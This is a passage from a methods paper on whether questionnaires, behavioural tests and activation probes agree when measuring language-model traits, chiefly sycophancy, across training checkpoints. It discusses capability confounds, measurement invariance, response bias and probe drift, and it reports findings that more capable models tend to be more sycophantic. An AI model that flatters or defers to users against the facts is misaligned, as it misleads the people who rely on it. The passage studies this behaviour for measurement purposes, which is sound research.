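where s is the score it would get if it understood everything and g is the score from guessing. With s at 0.7 and g at 0.5, the score rises from 0.52 to 0.68 as u grows from 0.1 to 0.9, although s, the part that reflects the trait, never changes. If u grows in the same way on two tests, their scores will correlate perfectly apart from noise, whatever the tests are about.

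Averaging over many independent training runs should remove a nonsense correlation between two wandering series, since it is as likely to be negative as positive. A correlation caused by growing capability will remain, because capability grows in every run. Differencing removes the effect of a steady rise in capability, but not the effect of an ability that improves in jumps.

### Convergent and discriminant correlations rise together

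Suppose two tests of sycophancy and two of verbosity all correlate at .9 with capability. If the tests have nothing else in common, any two of them will correlate at .9 × .9, or .81. If the two sycophancy tests also both measure sycophancy slightly, enough to add .04 to their correlation, their convergent correlation is .85. That would look excellent on its own, but the discriminant correlations between the sycophancy and verbosity tests are .81.

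Campbell and Fiske's comparison therefore gives some protection against mistaking shared capability for a shared trait, provided capability affects all the tests about equally. If capability correlates at .9 with both sycophancy tests but at .5 with the verbosity tests, the sycophancy tests will correlate at .81 with each other and at .45 with the verbosity tests, even if none of them measures its intended trait. Tests of the comparison trait should therefore require about as much understanding as tests of the trait under study. Capability can also hide agreement between two tests of one trait. If it strongly raises scores on one and lowers scores on the other, the two will correlate negatively.

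Most of the evidence on how strongly trait tests depend on capability comes from finished models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety benchmarks with a capability score across 26 chat models. The score was the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks, the weighted sum of their results that varies most between models. ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, had a rank correlation of .82 with this score, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had one of .81. Even if these two tests shared nothing but capability, they would correlate with each other at about .67.

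Sycophancy scores, where higher means less sycophantic, correlated −.67 with capability, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues count this as a low correlation because they are looking for benchmarks that don't improve automatically as models get more capable. In a study of agreement between methods, a negative correlation with capability is as much of a problem as a positive one of the same size.

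How closely a score tracks capability can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the subject of the test. Ren and colleagues used two measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, on the same knowledge benchmark. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at .955, but root mean squared calibration error correlated at only .20. Researchers who can choose between scores should prefer the one that depends less on capability. These correlations are across models from 2024 or earlier, though, and could be quite different across checkpoints from a single training run.

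### Partial correlation

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would correlate among checkpoints of equal capability. For scores x and y and a capability score z, it is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

For the two sycophancy tests, the partial correlation is (.85 − .81)/(1 − .81), or .21, so the convergent correlation of .85 came almost entirely from capability. The partial correlation is very sensitive to small errors in the tests' correlations with capability. If those were .88 instead of .9, it would be .34, and at .92 it would be .02. The effective sample sizes typical of a single run are too small to estimate correlations that accurately.

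The formula also assumes that z measures capability perfectly. Suppose x and y share only capability, so r_xy is .81 and the partial correlation should be zero. A capability score with a reliability of .8 correlates with each test at .9 × √.8, or .805. The partial correlation is then (.81 − .648)/(1 − .648), or .46. Controlling for a fairly good benchmark has therefore removed less than half of the correlation, although all of it is due to capability.

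| Control for capability | Two tests of one trait | Tests of different traits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | .85 | .81 |
| Score with a reliability of .8 | .57 | .46 |
| Perfect score | .21 | 0 |

After controlling for capability, two sycophancy tests correlate at .57, but tests of different traits still correlate at .46, which shows how much of capability's effect remains. The .57 alone is therefore not strong evidence of a shared trait, and a study needs discriminant correlations even when it controls for capability.

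Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the same error with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. In their simulation of 120 days, the two correlated at .49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of .4, reduced it only to .33. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times, controlling for the ratings, and found a significant relation in 92% of the runs.

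A larger sample makes this worse, because the leftover correlation isn't due to chance, so more data make it easier to detect. Even with correlations of .2 and a reliability of .8, a sample of 30,000 would give a false positive 25% of the time. More independent checkpoints would likewise make a researcher more confident in a relation that capability fully explains.

A researcher who knows the reliability of the capability score can correct for measurement error by dividing each correlation with capability by the square root of that reliability. In the example, the true reliability of .8 gives the correct partial correlation of zero, but assuming .85 gives .20 and assuming .75 gives −.40. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which use several measures to estimate an unobserved quantity and the error in each measure. Averaging benchmarks is a simpler way to reduce the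 error. The average of four benchmarks with reliabilities of .8 and independent errors has a reliability of .94, which lowers the false partial correlation from .46 to .20.

Reliability also depends on which part of training the checkpoints come from. A benchmark can distinguish early checkpoints from late ones very well, yet the differences between its scores on the last 30 checkpoints can be mostly noise, because capability hardly changes there.

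### When the control removes the trait

Capability may be part of how a trait develops, as well as a nuisance variable. A model can't defer to users before it can recognise their opinions, and learning to recognise them might make it sycophantic. If so, controlling for capability would remove real trait variance, and two good methods would appear to disagree.

The same correlations can arise whether the tests measure the trait very well or barely at all. In the earlier example, the tests correlate at .85 with each other and at .9 with capability. Capability might affect both scores directly, with the trait contributing almost nothing. Or each test might measure only the trait, with a little error, and the trait might correlate at .98 with capability because the two develop together. Each test would then correlate at .92 with the trait, and all the observed correlations would be the same,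 including the partial correlation of .21.

*Why controlling for a variable doesn't usually work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the general point that observational data can fit several causal models equally well. Researchers have to assume which variables affect which, or intervene and see what changes.

Controlling for capability makes sense when an ability changes the score without changing the disposition, as when a model learns to use a rating scale or reply in the required format. It is also necessary to show that a questionnaire measures something other than general ability. It is a mistake when the ability is part of the trait by definition, as recognising a test is part of evaluation awareness. It can also be a mistake when the aim is to test whether two methods follow the same development. Even then, a high correlation without the control isn't convincing, because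 many unrelated scores rise during pretraining.

For sycophancy, both positions are partly right. Learning the conversation format is a nuisance factor, but learning to recognise a user's opinion is arguably part of the trait, so it is safer to control only for a model's grasp of the format than for capability in general.

An intervention could separate capability from the trait more cleanly. Researchers could rerun late training with a different number of sycophantic replies in the text, much as Biderman and colleagues reran it with changed pronouns. The two resulting models would be nearly equal in capability, so capability could hardly explain a difference between them that appeared in both the questionnaire and the behavioural test.

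### Brain alignment and two kinds of competence

Comparing a measure with abilities that develop at different times can help show which ability it depends on. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did this for brain alignment, which is how well a model's activations predict the brain activity of people reading or hearing the same text. They measured brain alignment at 34 checkpoints of eight Pythia models, using five sets of brain recordings, and compared it with formal competence (knowledge of grammar) and functional competence (which includes reasoning and knowledge of the world).

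Brain alignment stayed near the level of an untrained model for about 128 million tokens, then rose steeply and levelled off at around 8 billion. Formal competence levelled off at about 4 billion, but functional competence kept growing. Formal competence predicted brain alignment significantly better than functional competence did (p < .002). Comparing the two predictors is more informative than a single correlation, since all three measures rise at some point in training.

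The evidence still depends mostly on one early transition. The p-value comes from comparing the fit across cross-validation folds, which divide up the same checkpoints in different ways, so it exaggerates the amount of independent evidence.

As a negative control, AlKhamissi and colleagues also used the activations to predict activity in V1, an early visual area of the brain. The accuracy of these predictions hardly changed during training. If the activations had become better at predicting brain activity of any kind, it should have risen too. The neutral remark in Huang and Cai's sycophancy test has a similar purpose.

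The study also measured how humanlike a model is by correlating its loss on each word (how badly it predicted the word) with the time people take to read that word. This measure and the first one correlated strongly over roughly the first 2 billion tokens. Afterwards the correlation faded, and in larger models it became negative. The two measures of human likeness therefore agreed only while the models were learning the basics of language, as one would expect if both scores depended on those basics.

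AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the models surpassed human language ability. Another explanation for part of the change is that brain alignment hardly varies after 8 billion tokens, which leaves little variation to correlate.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to lose brain alignment while keeping their ability to model language. They did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models that kept their alignment. This intervention is better evidence of a link between brain alignment and language ability than a correlation across checkpoints, although removing the alignment may have damaged language ability in other ways.

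### Reading times and a relation that reverses

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a word in its context. People tend to read surprising words more slowly, so a model's surprisal can help predict reading times. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, tested this at the public checkpoints of eight Pythia models. They first predicted reading times from simple features such as word length, then added surprisal and measured how much the prediction improved.

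For most sizes, the improvement was largest after 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. It then shrank for the rest of training, while the models kept getting better at predicting text. At step 1,000, a model's size had no systematic relation to its fit to reading times. By the end, larger models fitted worse without exception. Oh and Schuler conjecture that the models had become better than people at predicting words, especially nouns and adjectives. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that models fit best when their predictions most resemble the statistics of short word sequences.

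Partial correlation handles a reversal like this poorly because it removes only linear relations. Suppose two scores rise until capability reaches a middle level and then fall symmetrically. If the checkpoints are spread evenly over the range, neither score is linearly correlated with capability, so the partial correlation equals the original one even though capability fully determines both scores. A researcher could plot each score against capability to see the curve, then fit a curve instead of a line or compare only checkpoints of similar capability.

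### Activations that predict task performance

When the trait is a capability, both methods should detect its growth. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to read Olmo 3 7B's activations on a question and predict how often the model would answer correctly. They wanted to monitor training without generating long answers, and the probe made testing a checkpoint about 16 times faster.

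The probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher value to a randomly chosen question the model usually gets right than to one the model usually gets wrong. Guessing gives .5. Averaged over six benchmarks, the probe reached .79, while a simpler linear probe and a prediction from the model's loss on the question both reached .58. A probe trained at step 200,000 still scored .75 on the last pretraining checkpoint.

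A probe on a model's activations can keep a high AUROC across checkpoints without detecting any change in the model. AUROC compares questions within a checkpoint, and some questions are hard for every checkpoint, so a probe can score well just by identifying those questions. A study that uses checkpoints as subjects can show that activations and behaviour agree only if the probe's average prediction follows the model's average performance from one checkpoint to the next.

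Liu and colleagues tested this more directly in a small experiment in the same paper. They added random noise to the weights of one checkpoint and gave it the same questions.

| Checkpoint | Actual average | Predicted average | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | .498 | .516 | .789 |
| Less noise | .459 | .504 | .776 |
| More noise | .292 | .456 | .760 |

With more noise in the weights, actual performance fell by 20.5 points but the probe's prediction fell by only 6, while AUROC hardly changed. Noisy weights are unusual, but the results for Apertus show a similar pattern in ordinary training. A probe trained at step 400,000 had an AUROC of .78 on that checkpoint and .74 on the last one, while its mean squared error rose from .080 to .138. A new probe trained on the last checkpoint had an error of .109, so about half of the increase came from using the old probe.

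### Training step, loss or benchmark score

A researcher who decides to control for capability can choose between several measures of it.

| Control | Advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training step or tokens | Known exactly | Capability grows unevenly with it |
| Loss on a fixed text | Precise at every checkpoint | Measures prediction of text, not understanding of the test |
| Benchmark score | Closer to the abilities a test requires | Noisy, and often at chance level early on |

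Training step has no measurement error, but it is an imperfect stand-in for capability. Controlling for it also removes any steady change in the trait, even change unrelated to capability. Loss is more useful than training step when a study combines several model sizes. Oh and Schuler found that the fit to reading times followed one continuous curve across sizes when plotted against how well each checkpoint predicted text.

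The weak result for loss in Liu and colleagues' study doesn't count against using loss to compare the average capability of checkpoints, because they used the loss on each question to predict success on that question. But after pretraining, loss on ordinary text becomes a worse guide to capability, because post-training teaches a model to write good replies rather than to predict such text.

Benchmarks have the opposite problem early in training. AlKhamissi and colleagues left the three smallest Pythia models out of their functional comparison because these models couldn't beat chance on many of the tests. Their results for SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, also contain erratic scores. Accuracy on the science test ARC-Easy was .68 at 2.5 trillion tokens, .25 at the next two checkpoints and .67 at the one after. Scores on two other tests also fell to about chance at the same two checkpoints,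 while scores on the remaining three hardly changed. A fault in the testing or in the published table is more likely than a temporary loss of ability, especially since the table's averages don't match its individual scores. Those two low ARC-Easy values would distort any partial correlation that used the benchmark as a control.

For sycophancy, a comprehension check in the same format as the trait test is probably better than any of these general measures. Researchers could ask the checkpoint only which opinion the user expressed. Results from a checkpoint that can't answer should not count as evidence about sycophancy.

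## Does a measure capture the same trait at every checkpoint?

A checkpoint can pass a comprehension check and still produce scores that relate to sycophancy differently from a later checkpoint's. The usual measurement model shows how:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The loading is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the intercept is the score at a trait level of zero. Both can change as a network trains, although psychologists usually treat them as fixed properties of a test. For example, if a checkpoint understands a share u of the prompts and guesses on the rest, its loading is u.

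Suppose a model's trait level is 2 throughout training, the intercept is zero, and the loading rises from 0.2 to 1.0. The score then rises from 0.4 to 2.0. If a second method's loading grows in the same way, the two methods' scores will correlate perfectly across checkpoints (apart from error), although the trait never changed. If a test of a different trait, constant at 1, has the same rising loading, its score will rise from 0.2 to 1.0 and correlate perfectly with both. Discriminant correlations can expose this problem, as they can with shared capability.

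A change in one method's loading can also make two methods that measure the same trait appear to disagree. If the trait falls from 2 to 1 while one method's loading doubles from 0.5 to 1, that method's score stays at 1, but the score from a method with a constant loading would fall.

### Levels of invariance and kinds of change

Measurement invariance means that a score relates to the trait in the same way at every checkpoint. Meredith's 1993 definition, quoted in *Position* (2025), requires subjects with the same trait level to have the same distribution of scores regardless of group. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, describes the standard three-step test, in which each step adds a requirement to the one before.

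| Invariance | What must be equal | How it could fail between two checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | The earlier checkpoint answers sycophancy and verbosity items alike, and the later one distinguishes them |
| Metric | Loadings | An item about praising weak work reflects sycophancy more strongly after SFT |
| Scalar | Intercepts | After DPO, the model picks a higher number on every item, though it is no more sycophantic |

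A correlation across checkpoints compares their scores directly, so it needs scalar invariance. For rating-scale answers, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) instead calls for threshold invariance, meaning that the trait level at which an answer changes, for instance from 3 to 4, stays the same.

Researchers who survey employees before and after a training programme have a similar problem. In 1976, Robert Golembiewski and colleagues distinguished three kinds of change in such surveys. Alpha change is a real change in the trait on an unchanged scale, as when fine-tuning on flattering replies makes a model flatter people more. In beta change, the respondent uses the scale differently, as when a model starts to choose 4 where it used to choose 3 for the same behaviour. In gamma change, the concept takes on a new meaning. An early checkpoint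 might score high on deference without being sycophantic, because it tends to copy recent words, including the user's answer. A later one might score high out of sycophancy, repeating the answer because the user believes it.

The shifting motives in the text used to extract the evil persona vectors could be another gamma change. Researchers who want to know whether two methods measure the same trait need alpha change, but beta and gamma change can be mistaken for it.

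### One subject per checkpoint

The standard test of invariance estimates loadings from how answers to different items correlate across the people in each group, then checks whether forcing the loadings or intercepts to be equal between groups makes the model fit noticeably worse. A checkpoint is a single subject with one trait level, so there are no correlations across subjects from which to estimate its loadings. A score of 2.0 could come from a loading of 1 and a trait level of 2, or from a loading of 0.5 and a trait level of 4.

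Repeated items solve part of the problem. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) describes the Rasch model, in which the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between a person's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

For sycophancy, θ would be a checkpoint's tendency to yield and b how hard it is to make a model yield on a given item. If only θ changes, the log-odds of yielding change by the same amount on every item. Suppose the log-odds on three items are −1, 0 and 1 at one checkpoint. If they are 0, 1 and 2 at a later checkpoint, the trait may have risen by 1. If they are 0, 1 and −1 instead, the third item no longer relates to the others as it did before.

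This is called differential item functioning. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) describes it as an item being relatively easier or harder for some students than for others of the same ability. Researchers can remove such items and compare checkpoints on the rest. With Huang and Cai's moral accounts, this might leave few items for comparing pretraining checkpoints, since knowing which accounts one checkpoint yielded on did little to predict which ones the next would yield on.

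Comparing items can't reveal a change that affects them all equally. If a model becomes more inclined to change any answer, regardless of who is talking to it, the log-odds could rise by 1 on every item, which would look the same as a rise of 1 in sycophancy. Telling the two apart requires a control condition, such as Huang and Cai's neutral remark.

Prompts can vary the trait within a checkpoint. A researcher could prompt each checkpoint to answer once as a flatterer and once as a blunt critic, then compare the two scores. If the gap between them grows from 0.2 to 1.0 during training, the score has become five times as sensitive to the instruction. That increase estimates the change in the measure's loading on the trait only if the instruction changes the trait equally at every checkpoint, which is doubtful because later checkpoints follow instructions better.

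### Questionnaires

Early checkpoints may choose numbers based on how often those numbers appear in the training text, but the evidence on response habits comes from finished models. Contreras cites a 2023 study in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, a bias of up to 1.5 scale points.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate this kind of response bias from the trait by using items worded in both directions. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" a reverse one. Their model of an answer is

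x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait, b the response bias and ε noise, and k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse ones. The trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, and the bias pushes them in the same direction. With R_f and R_r as the average answers to forward and reverse items, the estimates are

θ̂ = m + ½(R_f − R_r)

b̂ = ½(R_f + R_r) − m

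On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4.2 on forward items and 3.8 on reverse ones has a trait estimate of 3.2, barely above the midpoint, and a bias of 1.0.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models. If models differ mainly in the trait being measured, those with higher average answers on forward-scored items should have lower averages on reverse-scored items. The two averages correlated negatively in a sample of 20,993 people (−.69 to −.82, depending on the trait) but positively in the models (.61 to .81). Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Some models favoured high numbers and others favoured low ones, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

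Five models, including SmolLM3, gave the same number for every questionnaire item. This is inconvenient for checkpoint studies because SmolLM3 has one of the longest public series of checkpoints. The probabilities behind those answers may still differ between items, so they are worth checking before ruling out a questionnaire for SmolLM3.

High internal consistency doesn't show that a questionnaire measures a trait, because it can depend on how many items are reverse-scored. Across 29 personality and risk instruments, the share of reverse-scored items almost entirely predicted the average correlation between items (r = −.95). Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of internal consistency, was .85 to .96 for instruments with few or no reverse-scored items, but consistency was near zero for balanced ones. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*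 (2026) finds that repeated questionnaires contain stable information about individual models, though this information carries over less well between languages. Stability doesn't show that a questionnaire measures a trait either, because the biases that Meyer and colleagues measured were also stable.

They tested no base models or intermediate checkpoints, so how the bias develops during training is unknown. The bias was only weakly related to model size, but proprietary models had less of it than open ones. If it changes during training, a questionnaire with only forward items will show a change in the trait that never happened. Using equal numbers of forward and reverse-scored items prevents this because the bias cancels out of the trait estimate.

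Using equal numbers of forward and reverse items doesn't correct for a loading that changes between checkpoints. If the loading is λ, the model's trait is θ and the scale midpoint is m, then half the difference between the forward and reverse averages is λ(θ − m). The trait estimate is the midpoint plus this amount. On a scale with a midpoint of 3, a model whose trait stays at 4 would have an estimate of 3.2 when λ is 0.2 and 4.0 when λ is 1.0.

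Balancing also does not remove social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. A model with this tendency agrees that it keeps its cool and denies that it worries, just as a model low in neuroticism would. Contreras cites a 2024 study in which self-reports shifted by as much as 1.2 standard deviations in the desirable direction as a model answered more items, with a stronger effect in more capable models. Later checkpoints might therefore describe themselves as less sycophantic on a questionnaire only because they have learned which answers look better.

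### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test can be insensitive to the trait at some levels. Suppose a test records how often a model yields, and each one-unit rise in the trait adds 1 to the log-odds of yielding. If the log-odds rise from −5 to −4, the probability of yielding increases from 0.7% to 1.8%, which could easily go undetected in a few hundred trials. If they rise from −0.5 to 0.5, the probability increases from 38% to 62%, a change over 20 times as large.

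Checkpoints that score near 0% are hard to tell apart, which is called a floor effect, and a ceiling effect causes the same problem near 100%. Tests of different traits can correlate if their scores rise from the floor at the same point in training. Scoring in log-odds instead of percentages helps if the method uses the model's probabilities. But if the method samples replies, no score can recover a difference between two checkpoints that never showed the behavior being tested.

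Prompt format can affect scores more than the trait does. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes a study in which relabelling the options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Other work he reviews found that accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats. Training introduces new formats at particular points, such as the chat template at SFT, and a test in that format may suddenly become easier for the model to follow.

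Models can also choose an option because of its label or position. In Meyer and colleagues' lottery tasks, a risk-seeking model should choose the risky option whether it is labeled A or B. With balanced labels, the apparent consistency of the choices largely disappeared, as it had with the questionnaires. Huang and Cai's sycophancy test is partly protected from this bias because it plants each verdict in turn, so a general preference for the word "wrong" makes some flips easier and others harder.

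A researcher can present every item in several formats at each checkpoint. If the checkpoints rank in the same order in every format, a quirk of one format probably doesn't explain the order, although the model could still be getting better at all the formats together.

### Fixed and refitted probes

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with the weights trained to tell two kinds of text apart. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) distinguishes a frozen probe, which is fitted once and applied to every checkpoint, from a probe that is refitted at each checkpoint.

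In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training the model. The model still contained the information, but in a different arrangement. A linear map between the old and new activations plus a constant shift, fitted without labels, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance.

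Some probes last longer than this. The benchmark probes of Liu and colleagues still worked on much later checkpoints, but another probe in their study, which adjusted the model's own weights, fell from an AUROC of .67 to .56.

Refitting avoids the loss, but each new probe can pick up whatever feature separates the texts best at that checkpoint. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) checks for this with the cosine similarity between the directions before and after training. A low value can mean that training rearranged the model's activations, as in Dingeto's experiments, or that the new probe measures a different feature. Aligning the activations of the two checkpoints before comparing the directions would help distinguish these cases.

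A refitted probe can also improve much more than the behaviour it should track. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia models a list of six entities, each with its own task, followed by distracting text, and asked for the task of one entity. The 1.4-billion-parameter model answered correctly in 17.5% of trials at step 1,000 and 32% at the end of training. On the trials the model got wrong, the probe identified the right task in 23% of cases at step 1,000 and 83% at the end of training. A probe for sycophancy might likewise get better at finding the user's opinion in the activations while the model's tendency to follow that opinion hardly changes.

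Steering has a related weakness. At step 8,000, pushing the same model's activations towards the correct answer fixed 239 of 298 errors, but pushing them towards the probe's guess fixed only 56. By the end of training, the two methods fixed 241 and 174 of 271 errors. The early model was already easy to steer towards the correct answer, so better guesses by the probe may explain much of the later improvement. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, however, steering towards the correct answer also became much more effective over the same period.

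### Six moral directions over 37 checkpoints

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, refitted six probes at each of 37 early checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Each probe corresponds to one of the six moral concerns in Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It distinguishes sentences about that concern from matched neutral ones, and its weights define a direction in the activations. The average cosine similarity between the six directions measures how much they have in common.

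| Training step | Average cosine similarity | Probe accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | .06 | .51 |
| 1,000 | .18 | .73 |
| 2,000 | .31 | .87 |
| 5,000 | .34 | .97 |
| 36,000 | .29 | .96 to .98 |

An earlier version of this analysis produced a false pattern in which the similarity alternated between about .38 and .28, with spikes at multiples of 5,000 steps. Training a probe involves random numbers, and that version ran in batches without a fixed random seed. The pattern disappeared when every checkpoint used the same seed. The gap between the two false levels was twice as large as the real decline after step 5,000, yet the error could not be seen in the accuracy curve, which was smooth in both versions.

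The probes were probably so sensitive to the seed because each has 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences. Many directions separate so few sentences equally well, and the seed affects which one training finds. Fixing the seed makes the checkpoints more comparable, but another seed could still give a somewhat different curve, so averaging over several seeds would be safer.

A direction depends on the method used to compute it, too. Reblitz-Richardson also computed directions by subtracting the average activation for neutral sentences from the average for moral ones, much as researchers do for persona vectors. These directions had a cosine similarity of only about .7 to those from the probes. At the first layer, the directions for the six themes had an average similarity to one another of .41 with this method and .22 with the probes.

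A probe can detect different things at different checkpoints even when its training sentences stay the same. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a companion paper on the same checkpoints, found that a probe could tell "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman" by step 1,000. Probes could not handle sentences whose moral meaning depends on a combination of milder words, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother or to humiliate him, until around step 5,000. A moral probe refitted at step 1,000 therefore probably detects single words, while a later one may also detect their combined meaning. One way to check is to train the probe on some kinds of sentence and test it on another kind that shares almost none of the key words, as the companion paper does.

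The simpler probe reached about 95% accuracy by step 4,000, so accuracy could show almost no change over the remaining 32,000 steps. The companion paper instead measures how much random noise can be added to the activations before the probe fails. A probe with less than 60% accuracy automatically gets the lowest value on this measure, so part of the measure's early rise only reflects accuracy passing 60%.

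### Features that appear and vanish

A crosscoder avoids the choice between frozen and refitted probes. It is a network that describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features, each of which responds to particular kinds of text. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about 1 billion parameters. They then estimated how much each feature helped the model choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the keys are" rather than "the keys is".

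Pythia's accuracy on this task rose from near chance to above 90% by 4 billion tokens and stayed there until the end of training, but the features that produced it kept changing. The table shows how the total effect of some features was divided among three checkpoints.

| What the feature responds to | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "man", alone or within a word | .52 | .01 | .46 |
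| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | .00 | 1.00 | .00 |
| Plural nouns for people | .02 | .68 | .30 |
| Prepositions | .00 | .01 | .99 |

The last two checkpoints shared many of their most important features, so the model didn't replace everything. Still, a model's score on a behavioural test can stay constant while the way it produces its answers changes. If the same happens with sycophancy, the feature that a frozen probe detects could disappear while the behaviour stays the same, and the probe and the behavioural test would seem to disagree.

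Describing what a feature responds to is partly subjective. Bayazit and colleagues also approximated the features' effects instead of measuring them by removing each feature individually. Crosscoders take a lot of compute to train on long series of checkpoints. Training one on three checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

### Changing activation geometry

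Scores based on activations can also change because the overall distribution of the activations changes. In many models, activations point in nearly the same direction whatever the text, which is called anisotropy. Holmström and colleagues compared four measures of how much multilingual models use the same internal representations for different languages. In the six models they present as representative, the average cosine similarity between two random activations ranged from .86 to .99.

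One of the four measures keeps only the directions that contain 98% of the variance in the activations. It then counts how many tokens fit another language's cluster better than their own. In some models, two directions contain that much variance. A probe couldn't identify the language from those two directions, but it was 96–99% accurate using the other directions. The measure showed strong sharing between languages because it discarded the directions that distinguish them.

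The smallest BLOOM model shows how this can affect a comparison across training. After instruction tuning, its highest score on this measure rose from .21 to .84. At the layer with the highest score, two directions now contained 98% of the variance, compared with 20 before. Another measure, based on whether a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages, rose only from .25 to .37.

In the 1.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model, both measures jumped between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so they would correlate strongly across its checkpoints. The languages probably became more mixed, since the neighbour measure correlated at .90 across 21 models with how well training in English transferred to other languages. But the first measure's jump from .13 to .79 is weak evidence of how much more mixed they became.

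If training adds the same vector c to every activation, every text's projection onto the persona vector v changes by c · v/‖v‖. Subtracting the average projection for neutral texts at the same checkpoint removes this shift in the intercept, but it doesn't correct for variance becoming concentrated in a few directions, which can change the loading.

Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting any such score with the average similarity of random activations and the number of directions that contain most of the variance. Both take little compute, even for a series of checkpoints. If a trait score jumps at the same checkpoint as either of them, the jump may reflect a change in geometry rather than in the trait, and a behavioural test is the obvious way to check.

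## Does a correlation within one run say anything about differences between models?

A training run can show whether a questionnaire score and a behavioural score change together as one model trains. But people who want to use the questionnaire usually want to know whether models with higher scores also behave more sycophantically than other models. Contreras compared models in this way. His factor analysis weighted the repeated answers so that each of the 25 models counted once, and the same weighting would count 500 checkpoints from one run as one model.

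### Opposite correlations in one data set

The invented scores below come from three training runs with three checkpoints each. Each cell gives the questionnaire score, followed by the behavioural score.

| Run | Early | Middle | Late | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2, 4 | 5, 7 | 8, 10 | 5, 7 |
| B | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 9, 9 | 6, 6 |
| C | 4, 2 | 7, 5 | 10, 8 | 7, 5 |

Within each run, both scores rise by 3 points from one checkpoint to the next, so they correlate at +1. Across the three runs, the scores correlate at −1, whether we compare run averages or the scores at any one checkpoint. This could happen if every model gradually learned the format of both tests, and run C's training text, which criticises flattery, also taught its model to admit to sycophancy and to avoid it.

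When every run has the same number of checkpoints, the covariance over all of them is a simple sum:

total covariance = within-run covariance + between-run covariance

The within-run part of the covariance uses each score's distance from the average of its own run, and the between-run part uses only the run averages. In this example they are 6 and −0.67, for a total of 5.33. The scores on each measure have a total variance of 6.67, so a researcher who pools all nine checkpoints will find a correlation of .80. This would look like strong support for the questionnaire, even though it ranks the three models in exactly the reverse order.

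Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, give an example with people in which the signs are the other way round. Everyone in it feels less anxious after a drink, but people who drink more are more anxious on average.

### Molenaar's two conditions

The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued in 2004 that results about differences between people apply to changes within a person only under strict conditions. Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, explains the argument with a cube of data whose axes are persons, variables and occasions. One slice of the cube holds many people's scores on a single occasion, and another holds one person's scores across many occasions. Because the slices contain different data, the variables need not correlate in the same way in both.

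A correlation within one person over time also holds across people if the process is ergodic. For normally distributed scores, this requires the process to be stationary, which means that it has a constant average and no cycles, and that the dependence between two occasions varies only with the time between them. It also requires every person to follow exactly the same dynamic model.

Molenaar writes that learning and development almost always violate stationarity. Training violates it too, because it is meant to change the model. A plateau in training might be nearly stationary, but it has little trait variance to correlate.

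The other condition is just as hard to meet. Hamaker and Schuurman point out that it requires everyone to have the same average over time. If language models met it, no model would be more sycophantic than another in the long run, so a questionnaire would have no lasting differences to detect.

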